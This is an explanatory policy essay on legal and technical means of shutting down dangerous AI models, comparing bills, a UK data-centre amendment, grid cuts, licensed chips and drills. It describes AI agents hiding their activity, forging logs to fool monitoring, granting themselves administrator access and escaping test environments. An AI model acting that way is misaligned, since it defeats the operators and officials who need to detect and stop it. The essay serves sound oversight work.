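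The main objection is that a remote switch is a backdoor, meaning a deliberate weakness that an attacker could find and use. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article, compares H.R. 9917 to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip gave the government a guaranteed way to read encrypted messages, and researchers found a serious flaw in it the following year. The article warns that AI is becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems, so a switch for AI would be a point of failure in all of them. It also argues that foreign governments would be unlikely to buy American AI agents if an American company could turn them off remotely.

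One reply, acknowledged in the article itself, is that the comparison has limits. The Clipper Chip threatened confidentiality because an intruder might have read private messages, whereas a shutdown switch threatens availability because an intruder might turn the model off. A switch that can only stop a model doesn't expose anyone's data, and the owner can turn the model back on afterwards, so a false alarm at an office is fairly easy to fix. This is less reassuring for a water system, where even a short interruption could hurt people.

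Most of H.R. 9917's duties would not need a backdoor. The bill requires a company to maintain the ability to stop a system, although critics describe it as forcing companies to "embed" a switch in their systems, as the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) puts it. A company can already turn off a model on its own servers, and an attacker who broke in could probably turn it off too, with or without the law. The company would still need to protect its shutdown controls, especially if the law led it to connect many separate controls to one central switch.

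The objection is much stronger for copies on other people's machines, where a remote switch would give an outsider power it doesn't have now. Hosted copies could be handled more safely, as on Bedrock, where Anthropic can ask for a stop but only AWS can carry it out. An attacker who took over Anthropic's systems would still have to get a false request past AWS. On a classified network, the customer could hold the only switch. Outsiders would then have no control over it, but a shutdown would depend on the customer being willing to use it.

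## Can the duty be placed on data centres, chips or electricity instead?

A legislature could avoid having to trace copies by defining the shutdown duty by computer rather than by model. The law would require the company that operates certain computers to stop whatever is running on them, whoever owns it. The company would not need to know whether it was stopping an original model, a fine-tuned version or a distilled one.

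Placing the duty on data centres, chips or electricity makes the drafting much easier. SB 1047's $10 million limit and the EU's one-third test are both meant to settle whose model a modified version is, and a rule about machines doesn't have to answer that question. It also gives officials somebody to contact about a downloaded or stolen copy, at least if the copy runs in a commercial data centre. Axios reports that companies are experimenting with a similar approach internally, using defences that shut down the resources a rogue agent needs as well as the agent itself.

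The main drawback of closing a data centre is that unrelated work stops too. The British government says data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation", in a passage that the MP Alex Sobel read to the House of Commons (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). A building that houses a dangerous agent may also house a hospital's records. Closing one building also leaves copies in other buildings untouched, so a service that runs in ten data centres might only slow down.

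How much these drawbacks matter depends on whether the law applies to one customer's rented machines, a whole building, its electricity or, perhaps in future, individual chips.

### One customer's rented machines

Besides its duty on developers, SB 1047 placed a duty on anyone operating a large computing cluster, and that duty applied at the level of a single customer. The bill defined such a cluster as a set of machines with very fast connections that could train AI and perform at least 10^20 operations a second, which would take roughly 100,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

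The operator needed written procedures for any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. It had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep records. It also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models under the customer's control, regardless of who had made the models. Other customers could have kept working, so a shutdown would have caused little collateral damage.

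The bill's weakness was that its threshold was based on the computing power needed to train a model, and running one takes far less. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, points out that the sites able to run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it. A thief could run a stolen copy on a few rented servers, far below the threshold, and the bill would not have required the operator to have any procedure for that customer.

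The gap was probably smaller in practice, since a cloud company can usually cut off a customer who doesn't pay. But the bill didn't specify when an operator had to use its shutdown capability, and it gave no official direct power to order a shutdown.

### A whole data centre

In spring 2026, Sobel, a British Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect essential services from cyberattacks. The amendment would create a power to close entire data centres. Sobel worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, plus one independent. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records Sobel's complaint that there is "no big red button to shut down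 a data centre".

The amendment would not have created the button directly. Under the text in the UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), the government could have made regulations letting a minister direct the shutdown of either data centres or "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre". The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

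- something had compromised a relevant network or information system
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused this or contributed to it
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life

The power did not depend on whether the AI had acted autonomously, so it could have covered a criminal's use of a model that follows instructions, a case that H.R. 9917 handles badly.

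The amendment's regulations would also have had to require operators to install the equipment needed to comply, keep a secure channel open to the minister, and hold regular exercises to check that they could receive and carry out a direction safely. Before reopening, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. An operator that ignored these requirements would have committed an offence, and the regulations could have let officials close the premises or turn off the systems. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent of the exercises or the reopening rule.

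The minister would have had seven days to explain a shutdown to Parliament. If officials used the enforcement powers, "the operator or provider" could have applied to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. Compensation matters more under a hardware rule than under most others, because many of the people it hurts have done nothing wrong. But the amendment did not mention the other businesses using the same data centre.

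The drafters' definition of "used or deployed" brought back a problem that a hardware rule should avoid. It required a system to be made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to providers and operators of essential services. An agent that a company kept to itself might not meet that test, and neither might a thief's private copy, even one attacking hospitals from a British data centre. A court might have read the words broadly enough to cover such a case, but a minister would want that settled before an attack.

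Sobel described a broader power than the text provided. He told MPs it would apply where there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong" and would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. But the text required an existing compromise, and a model still in training is not available to anyone. ControlAI emphasised that the amendment could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. That wording appears only in a list of subjects for the government's six-monthly reports, so it would not have widened the shutdown power.

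MPs debated the amendment on June 16 along with many others. In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones tried again in the House of Lords, calling the powers a "vital safety net" (ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government refused, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available or somebody developed it elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, summarising a BBC report).

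This is a good objection to using a national hardware rule to get rid of a model. It is less convincing when the rule is used against an agent that is attacking British hospitals from machines in Leeds, because switching those machines off might at least interrupt the attack. But it is unclear how often the machines would be in Britain. Smith (2026) notes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the country depends on American and Chinese models, and many of the machines running them are presumably abroad too.

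In October the government tabled its own clause on AI, which Smith describes as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their models, backed by sanctions. This power might help officials discover a dangerous model, but inspecting and testing a model doesn't shut it down. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on November 24, and it was still going through Parliament at the end of that month, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

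### Cutting the electricity

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut its power quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, let alone one whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away.

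The white paper places a power cut at the end of a series of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud company | It has accounts that no human knows about |
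| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force others to cut its network connections | Internet carriers, exchanges and the operator of a shared data centre | Many companies have to act, and missing one connection leaves a way out |
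| 6. Cut power from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Most shutdown laws and bills work at the third step. SB 1047's cluster duty and the British amendment belong at the fourth.

Officials might simply disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency, so Colgan and colleagues use a less extreme scenario to consider when anyone would need the sixth. A developer licenses its closed model to a mid-sized firm, which fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments that it describes as consulting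 fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's own billing account, so no complete list of its access exists. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

This is almost exactly the customer's fine-tuned version (item 6 in the eight-item example), running where its developer can't stop it. SB 1047 would not have given most such customers a shutdown duty, and H.R. 9917 would exempt a firm of this size. A rule about machines is therefore most useful in cases like this, where the rules about models are weakest.

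Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could still fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Locating the agent is a serious problem in their own scenario, where the people best placed to find it are reading logs that it has forged.

Backup power is a more basic obstacle. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep them working when the grid fails, and the white paper cites two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Somebody would therefore have to switch off the generators as well. An operator willing to do that could shut down the machines instead. If the operator refused, officials would have to enter the building, and cutting the grid connection would have added very little.

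The white paper regards the courts as the realistic route when companies won't act voluntarily, and the grid as "at best a weak backstop". A judge could order the operator to shut down, but this takes time, during which the agent might copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Preparing for a power cut is only worthwhile for the first kind. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends investing in resilience beforehand by restricting what an AI could attack.

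Even a successful power cut would leave the weights on the disks, so an order would also need to cover what happens once the electricity comes back.

Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. This is a fair criticism of California's recommendations, at least as the governor's office has summarised them, and of H.R. 9917 on electricity. It is a little harsh on H.R. 9917 overall, since the bill lists technical capabilities that companies must maintain. The British amendment, which falls outside the white paper's American scope, went further than either by requiring equipment and exercises, but it also left the generators to later regulations.

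### Chips that need a licence

A more ambitious idea is to build the control into the chips. Each chip would have a unique identity and would work at full speed only with a valid licence, a short digital message cryptographically signed by the issuer. The chip would check the signature, then run until the licence expired or a set number of operations had been used up. The issuer would stop the machines by not renewing the licence. This would work without anyone entering the building, even if the data centre had its own generators.

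The length of the licence determines how quickly a shutdown takes effect. A chip with a 30-day licence could keep running a dangerous agent for up to 30 days after the decision to stop it. A five-minute licence would be much better in an emergency, but the chip would need constant contact with the issuer, and a fault at the issuer could shut down thousands of innocent businesses. OpenAI's 35-second halt system involves a smaller version of the same trade-off.

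Licensing would also give the issuer great power. An attacker who stole the signing key could issue licences to anyone, and one who disabled the issuer could stop every chip that depended on it. Foreign buyers would have the same reason to avoid these chips as to avoid AI agents that an American company can turn off remotely. But because the check would be in the hardware, someone who downloaded or stole a model could not remove the check by changing the software that runs the model.

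The general argument for controlling AI through hardware is several years old. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a paper by academics and industry experts, some from OpenAI, that argues computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and has a very concentrated supply chain. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so a rule for those companies could eventually cover most of the world's large-scale AI.

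Progress towards licensed chips has been slow. Neither H.R. 9917 nor California's recommendations would require them, and in August 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publicly opposed building kill switches into its products. A requirement would also apply mainly to new chips, unless manufacturers could add the check to old ones through an update. Chips already in use could run today's models for years, so licensing could at best help later.

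### The eight items under a hardware rule

Suppose the developer's internal agents, its training run and its own fine-tuned version all use machines it rents from the operator of a large cluster. For the British column, suppose also that every item runs in a British data centre, that the government has written the necessary regulations, and that each item in turn causes the emergency.

| Item | SB 1047's duty on cluster operators | The British amendment |
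|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer service | No, because the developer runs it on its own servers | Yes |
| 2. Copy hosted by a cloud company | Probably not, if the host runs the copy itself | Yes |
| 3. Internal agents | Yes | Doubtful, because only staff use them |
| 4. Successor in training | Yes | Probably not, because nobody can use it yet |
| 5. Developer's own fine-tuned version | Yes | Yes, if enough people or an essential service can use it |
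| 6. Customer's fine-tuned version | Only if the customer rents enough computing power to train a covered model | Yes, on the same condition as item 5 |
| 7. Older model with published weights | Only for users that rent as much | The same, but only for copies in data centres |
| 8. Stolen copy | Only if the thief rents as much | Doubtful, if the thief keeps it private |

The first column is less worrying than it looks for items 1 and 2, because SB 1047 also placed a separate duty on developers that covered item 1 and sometimes item 2. The British amendment had no such developer duty. But if a widely used system caused the emergency, the minister could have closed the whole data centre, which would have stopped every other item in the same building, including those marked doubtful.

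A power cut would also stop anything in the building once the generators were off. Chip licensing could in principle stop all eight items, including the stolen copy, wherever they ran, but only on chips that had the check. In both cases someone would first have to work out which machines to stop, or accept stopping a great many.

Hugging Face had this problem in July. It could have switched off its own servers, but it didn't know whose machines were running the agents' models.

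## How could a definition be both meaningful and achievable?

A register of running models would make those machines easier to find. Each large developer would list every set of weights it holds or has supplied, the versions made from it, the companies running it and the people who can stop it. If these registers had existed in July, officials could have asked the few companies with suitable models to check theirs for tests of hacking ability. That would have given OpenAI a reason to look for its own agents, though it might still have taken days to recognise them.

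A register also helps with models that have no public name. An official could order a developer to stop one registered model and everything made from it, including a fine-tuned version unknown outside the company. Feldgoise and colleagues add that officials may need to know how to contact whoever can carry out a stop. Finding the right person at a cloud company could easily take longer than the shutdown itself.

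The register's entries should describe sets of weights and the computing clusters that run them, because a popular service may start and stop individual copies every minute. A careless developer could still leave something out, and no developer could list a stolen copy or most downloads of a published model. The register would also be very useful to a thief. The U.S. bill H.R. 9917 would exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws, but that would not keep out hackers. It would probably be safer for developers to hold their own registers and let officials inspect them.

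### Stop, instruct or warn

A law could vary a developer's duty with its control over each copy, rather than limiting the duty to copies the developer controls, as SB 1047 did. The developer would stop copies on machines it owns or rents and instruct other companies to stop the copies they host. For all other copies, it would stop supplying the model and warn the people who have it. A developer can comply with these duties even after publishing its weights.

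An instruction to stop achieves little if the host can ignore it. The law could require developers who supply weights to a particular customer to keep the right to demand that the customer stop running the model. It could also bind hosts directly, so that Amazon would have to turn off the Qwen models it hosts even without a request from Alibaba.

The duty to warn is much weaker. The developer could reach most downloaders only through a public warning, which would also tell criminals that the model is unusually good at breaking into hospitals. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, accepts that a power to switch models off "applies fully only to hosted, closed-weight models". Maldonado would therefore have any required evaluation of open-weight models take place before the weights are published.

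### Narrow measures, and when to skip them

Most stopping points allow both precise and blunt measures. As Feldgoise and colleagues explain, a network operator can block one internet address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. If a criminal is using a public model, blocking an address or restricting access may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several broader measures at once.

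Maldonado would have treated the Fable 5 flaw much like an ordinary software flaw. The government would have told Anthropic about it in confidence and set a deadline for fixing it. Regulators would have gone further only if the fix failed, and even then they could have required extra safeguards around writing attack code or limited the strongest models to approved users. Maldonado points out that a narrower option existed, since Mythos 5 came back on roughly these terms for about 100 vetted American institutions.

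This is persuasive when researchers have found a flaw that nobody has exploited. It would be much too slow for an agent that is already breaking into other companies' computers. In that case, the developer should stop every suspect job first and release the harmless ones as it learns more. Maldonado makes an exception for a "credible risk of catastrophic harm", but a law would have to define that risk.

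### Deadlines and drills

A single deadline would have to suit the slowest company involved, so a dangerous agent could keep running for hours on servers that the developer could stop in minutes. The events of 2026 suggest how quickly each group can act. OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, while Amazon's customers lost Fable 5 within five hours of the Commerce Department's letter.

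A deadline that starts with an official order has no effect until an official finds out about the danger. A second deadline could start when the developer receives a credible warning. OpenAI already tells its staff to pause a suspicious agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the law had required this in June, the staff who decided not to stop the evaluation would at least have had to rule out the danger first.

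Drills would show whether companies can meet the deadlines. An outside verifier could choose an entry from the register without notice, order a stop and time how long the model keeps producing output. The verifier would then check the machines' logs to confirm the job had not restarted elsewhere. To avoid disrupting customers, the developer could run the drill on part of the service and send customers' requests to the rest.

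California's proposals already include ongoing checks of the switch. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) also raises the idea of placing a verification organisation inside each frontier company to audit it regularly. Verifiers on site could arrange drills at very short notice, but they might become too friendly with the staff they work beside. A California law signed in September may reduce that risk, as it creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

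A drill should also test whether a model could interfere with the switch. The Washington Examiner article against kill switches describes a science-fiction scenario in which a rogue AI changes passwords to lock its operators out of its servers. That scenario became less far-fetched in July, when one of OpenAI's models gave itself administrator access to some of the company's systems. The people operating the switch therefore need credentials that the model can't change. Even a perfect drill would not show whether they could shut down a copy missing from the register.

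### Sealing the weights

Sealing the weights is a compromise between keeping them readable and deleting them. The developer would encrypt every copy it holds and split the key with an outside verifier, so neither could run the model alone. Investigators could still unlock one copy on an isolated machine. OpenAI did part of this when it encrypted its prototype in July, but presumably kept the whole key.

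Deletion could then wait until the investigation was over and a court had approved it. Sealing does not affect copies held by others, and it relies on the developer finding every version it saved during training. A dishonest developer could also keep an unencrypted copy, so the verifier would need to inspect its storage.

### Who may change the definition?

These techniques mostly settle what has to stop, but Klaassen and Frazier argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch and what would justify it. They cite a poll taken after the summer's incidents, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity and half wanted a pause in development. Such pressure could easily produce a law before legislators answer these questions. The article's title, which includes the words "if anyone," also allows that nobody should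 hold the power.

H.R. 9917 gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would also rewrite the definitions of a covered company and a covered system every year. The argument for delegating this is that an agency can probably correct an outdated definition much faster than Congress can. Developers keep finding cheaper ways to train capable models, so a cost threshold that catches every dangerous model today may miss some next year.

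A fixed definition gives companies more certainty. Renegotiating contracts with hosts could take months, and a rule revised every year might change before a company had finished. It also makes it harder for an official to change the law to target a company the government dislikes or excuse one it likes. But a bad definition is harder to contest in a statute than in an agency's rule, which companies and campaigners can usually comment on and challenge in court. A badly chosen number in a statute may stay until Congress votes again.

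The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley's bill on federal evaluations, takes a middle course. It would cover systems that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This prevents the department from broadening the law on its own, but it also means Congress could leave an outdated threshold in place by not voting.

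It seems better to divide the definition between the legislature and an agency. The legislature can set the meaning of "stop" and the duties of developers and hosts, since these shouldn't change much as models improve. The agency could adjust deadlines and add a cheap model that tests had shown to be dangerous. To limit abuse, the law could make each addition lapse after two years unless legislators approved it, and could require their approval before the agency removed a model that the statute covers.

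### Protection against arbitrary orders

A power broad enough to be useful in an emergency could also help an official punish a company. Lost Coast Outpost describes California's proposal as covering AI systems that state officials "deem dangerous", which leaves much to the officials' judgment. Rozenshtein calls the June export letter "standardless" and notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had already excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's action in that earlier dispute was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech.

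All of this is a good reason to require more than an official's word, though it doesn't prove that the June order was retaliation. Spencer Fane reports that on August 3, five senators asked the administration what standards and legal powers it would use to restrict models.

A few days before the letter arrived, in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein, Amodei supported a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", along with protection against political favouritism. Maldonado would add other safeguards, including written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, set timelines and an appeal. H.R. 9917 allows appeals and would make the Secretary report to Congress on the reasons for each order, though it sets no deadline.

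Advance notice works poorly when an attack is already under way. A law could instead let an order take effect immediately, require it to include written reasons, and end it after a few days unless a court extends it. An unjustified order could still do real damage in those few days, so the company might also need a right to compensation.

Maldonado also suggests that, before restricting an American closed model, the government should have to show that the same ability isn't already available from open-weight or foreign models. This makes sense when the worry is what customers might do with the model, because they could switch to another. But it would be the wrong test for a runaway agent, which needs to be stopped even if other models could do the same damage. The test might also protect every dangerous model after the first one with a given ability.

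### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration that combines these techniques. It comes from no bill, and the numbers are open to argument.

> **Illustrative clause: emergency stop of an AI model**
>
> (1) This section covers a model if the computing power used to train it costs, or its developer expects it to cost, more than $100 million at cloud prices when training begins. It also covers any model the agency adds after testing, and every version made from a covered model's weights.
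>
> (2) Stopping a model means ending every computation that runs or changes its weights, and every program it has started that the person stopping it can reach.
>
> (3) The agency may order a stop if it gives written reasons to believe that a model is causing, or will imminently cause, deaths, disruption of essential services or large-scale computer intrusion, and that no narrower measure would work in time. The order must name the models to stop, and it covers all versions made from them. It lapses after seven days unless a court extends it.
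>
> (4) After an order:
>
> (a) the developer must stop copies on computers it owns or rents, within 15 minutes for copies used for training, research or staff use, and within two hours for copies used by customers;
>
> (b) the developer must, within 30 minutes, instruct every company it has supplied under an individual agreement to stop its copies. That company, and any other company that offers a copy to customers, must stop its copies within six hours of an instruction from the developer or the agency;
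>
> (c) the developer must, within 24 hours, stop supplying all other copies and warn the holders it can identify.
>
> (5) A developer with credible evidence of harm described in (3) must pause the suspected jobs within 30 minutes unless it rules out the danger.
>
> (6) The agency may give an essential service up to 72 more hours to switch to a safe alternative.
>
> (7) The developer must seal the weights during a stop, keep a register of covered models, and carry out two unannounced, timed drills a year with an independent verifier.

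The clause has no exclusion for tests. A contained test harms no one, so it wouldn't meet the conditions in subsection (3), but an agent that escaped and attacked another company would. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, so such escapes are no longer rare.

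Subsection (3) also covers a model that helps a criminal by following instructions. It might not have covered Fable 5 in June, because the government would have had to explain in writing why an attack was imminent and why a patch would have been too slow.

Suppose the developer in the eight-item example receives an order naming its current model, the successor and the older model, and that all three meet the cost threshold.

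| Item | Would the clause stop it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Customer service | Yes, within two hours |
| 2. Copy hosted by a cloud company | Yes, within six hours of an instruction, if the law applies to the host |
| 3. Internal agents | Yes, within 15 minutes, but not every program they have started elsewhere |
| 4. Successor in training | Yes, within 15 minutes, because the order names it |
| 5. Developer's own fine-tuned version | Yes, within 15 minutes or two hours, depending on who uses it |
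| 6. Customer's fine-tuned version | Within two hours on the developer's servers; elsewhere, within six hours of an instruction if the customer obeys |
| 7. Older model with published weights | Only copies that the developer runs or that companies offer to customers |
| 8. Stolen copy | No |

The clause cannot stop the stolen copy or downloaded copies that people run for themselves. Officials would have to shut down the machines running those copies, if they could find them. The clause also doesn't stop a model that another company distilled from the current one, unless that model is covered in its own right and the order names it. A cloud company in another country might ignore the instruction.

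### Who would pay?

The shutdown capability itself should be fairly cheap for a large developer. Suppose a training run uses $100 million of computing power over 100 days, or about $42,000 an hour. A half-hour drill would waste about $21,000. If restarting the run also lost three hours of work, the total would be about $146,000. Two such drills a year would therefore cost less than $300,000. The register, the verifier and new contracts with hosts would add to the cost, but developers already need many of the same controls for security.

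Using the switch could cost far more. A company earning $7.3 billion a year from a model would lose about $140 million in revenue during a seven-day stop if its customers had no substitute. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that developers able to shut down their agents will win customers. Maldonado expects the June shutdown to make buyers more hesitant about using American models in critical operations. Both could be right, since a customer might trust a switch with published rules more than one that officials can use without explaining why.

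A small developer that trains cheap models would have no duties unless the agency added one of its models to those covered. If it runs a fine-tuned version of a covered model on its own machines, it would need a shutdown procedure and someone on call to carry it out. A shutdown might hurt it more than it would hurt the large developer, because its only product could depend on that model. Maldonado recommends exemptions for legitimate research by universities, small developers and small businesses. It would be reasonable to exempt them from the register and drills, but not from obeying a shutdown order, because a small company's agent can still attack a hospital.

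A shutdown requirement would burden open-weight publishers the least. A publisher would have to stop any copies it runs, but for most other copies it would only have to end downloads and send warnings. H.R. 9917 would also place little burden on these publishers. According to a news item from his office, Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though he did not rule out a role for them. A shutdown law could therefore give developers a small extra reason to publish their weights. Testing before publication would remove much of that advantage, but it would also make publishing slower and more expensive, and small publishers might not be able to afford it.
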